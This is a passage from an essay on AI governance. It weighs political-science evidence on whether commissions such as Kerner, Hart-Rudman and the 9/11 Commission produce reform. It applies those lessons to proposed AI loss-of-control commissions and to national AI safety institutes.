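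The ratings are the weaker of his two measures. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012), a set of reviews of the book, Loch Johnson pointed out that a score could rest on as few as two interviews, and that the median was six. The Bremer Commission on terrorism, which reported in 2000, scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission scored only 2.78, but Johnson, who had worked for it, thought it had achieved more, through quiet changes inside the agencies. Many of the raters had also served on commissions and may have been generous.

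Tama's reply in the same set of reviews explains much of his disagreement with Zegart. She counted a recommendation only if the agencies carried it out, while he counted it once the government adopted it. She also studied the 1990s, when no crisis forced Congress to act on intelligence, and in his own data, commissions did badly in such periods. Thomas Wolanin's older study of 99 commissions falls between theirs. It found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them.

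### Delay and agreement

The political scientist Kenneth Kitts studied five national security commissions and found that they helped presidents limit damage. *Commission the Truth*, Holland's review of Kitts's book, describes such panels as a president's "temporary shelter" from political storms. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke that a departing president left his successor three envelopes, one for each serious crisis. The first note told him to blame his predecessor, the second to appoint a commission, and the third to prepare three envelopes. As a candidate in 2008, Barack Obama said that "commission" was Washington-speak for "we'll get back to you later", but he created several as president.

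Commissions are often formed to deflect pressure, as critics say, but they can still lead to reform. In 2004 George W. Bush appointed a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, mainly to relieve the pressure after investigators found no such weapons in Iraq. Its unanimous 2005 report made 74 proposals. Within a year Bush had reorganized parts of the FBI and the Justice Department as the commission advised, even though the FBI's director opposed the change at the bureau. One Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission." Tama found that commissions formed to deflect pressure tend to produce more reform than those formed to influence policy, because the pressure is still there when they report. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, he adds that presidents can use commissions to gain power over reluctant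 agencies.

Even a crisis and a famous report may not be enough for a commission to change policy. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed a commission under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its report blamed white institutions for creating and maintaining the ghetto, and sold more than two million copies. By Tama's account, no significant change in policy followed.

It is also unclear whom commissions persuade. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments comparing a president who appointed a commission with one who acted directly. The public approved of both about equally, which suggests that presidents gain little popularity by appointing a commission to stall. People also did not expect a commission's policies to work any better. If commissions build agreement, they probably do so more among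 legislators than among voters.

Neither Zegart nor Tama measured delay. That would require comparing crises that led to a commission with similar ones that did not, to see where reform came sooner. Tama's sample contains only commissions, so his claim that reform would not have happened without them is based on case studies and statements from officials like the one at the Justice Department. This is reasonable evidence, but disasters also produce new laws without commissions.

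Timing is harder for AI, because a commission on loss of control is supposed to help prevent a disaster, and Tama's evidence suggests that commissions do best after one. The Hart-Rudman Commission suggests a partial solution. In January 2001 it warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and proposed an agency for homeland security. Hardly anyone paid attention until the September 11 attacks, after which Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the idea, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the next year. A commission on AI could likewise prepare a plan for use after a serious but survivable accident. The plan would have to focus on things that change slowly, such as which agency is in charge and who can demand records, because advice about particular models would soon be out of date.

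By Tama's measures, the proposals now before Congress start at a disadvantage. Congress would create Baird's commission with a broad mandate, during a crisis whose existence the president denies, and its members would include sitting committee leaders. Tama argues that a 2010 federal deficit commission failed partly because 12 of its 18 members were serving legislators, still under the same party pressures, and suggests appointing respected former members of Congress instead. The proposals could still succeed. The 9/11 Commission was congressional and had a broad mandate, and the National Security Commission on AI had no crisis either, yet Congress adopted much of its advice. Both commissions campaigned hard for their proposals. Just Security's *Investigating a Crisis*, which compares six investigatory commissions, notes that people now call for a "9/11-style" commission after every national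 shock, and that such commissions have a mixed record of creating momentum.

### Values and human purpose

In 2018, Kissinger proposed a commission to consider what people should want from AI and what it would do to human thought. Governments have since put far more staff into institutes than into commissions, but recent comparisons suggest that few experts expect the institutes to take up his questions.

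*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' capacity for safety research on six criteria: a national institute or program, dedicated funding, an official method of assessing risk, public government reports, published research by domestic institutions, and participation in international work. A country could meet all six without asking its citizens what AI is for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers the institutes' main achievement to be their move from high-level principles to structured tests and measurements. By that standard, an institute that spent its time on human purpose would be going backward. The paper also observes that Britain's institute has won more access to unreleased models than any other independent body.

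A more critical comparison, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), argues that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from safety in general toward national security, and that the change of name removed the concerns of civil society groups from its scope. People affected by AI therefore have less chance to challenge what it does. The paper rates the institute's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes results and makes its testing software available. However, its assessment of cooperation was too pessimistic. In April it called the international network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", partly because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing, but in July the British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together.

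Institutes can't avoid value judgments altogether, because someone has to choose what to test. A team that starts with hacking and biological weapons has decided that these matter more than, say, how well a model serves people who speak a minority language. Partly for this reason, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent. The institute would test models developed in Africa and study the risks that matter most there.

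An institute could also supply facts for the debate that Kissinger wanted. The British institute already studies how models influence people. It could, for example, follow students who use a chatbot for a year and find out whether they become worse at reasoning without it. If they did, its staff would have no special authority to decide how much of that loss to accept in return for the chatbot's help. The public and its representatives should decide that, and a commission that included philosophers, teachers and parents could at least set out the choice.

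A commission like the one Kissinger proposed would probably not change many laws. It would have had one of Tama's three advantages, appointment by a president, but it would not have followed a crisis, and its mandate would have been extremely broad. Still, the adoption of recommendations within two years is a poor test of such a commission's work. The Kerner Commission failed that test, yet millions of Americans bought or borrowed its report and argued about its account of their country. A president who wanted a similar debate about AI would have to appoint the commission without expecting it to lead to legislation.
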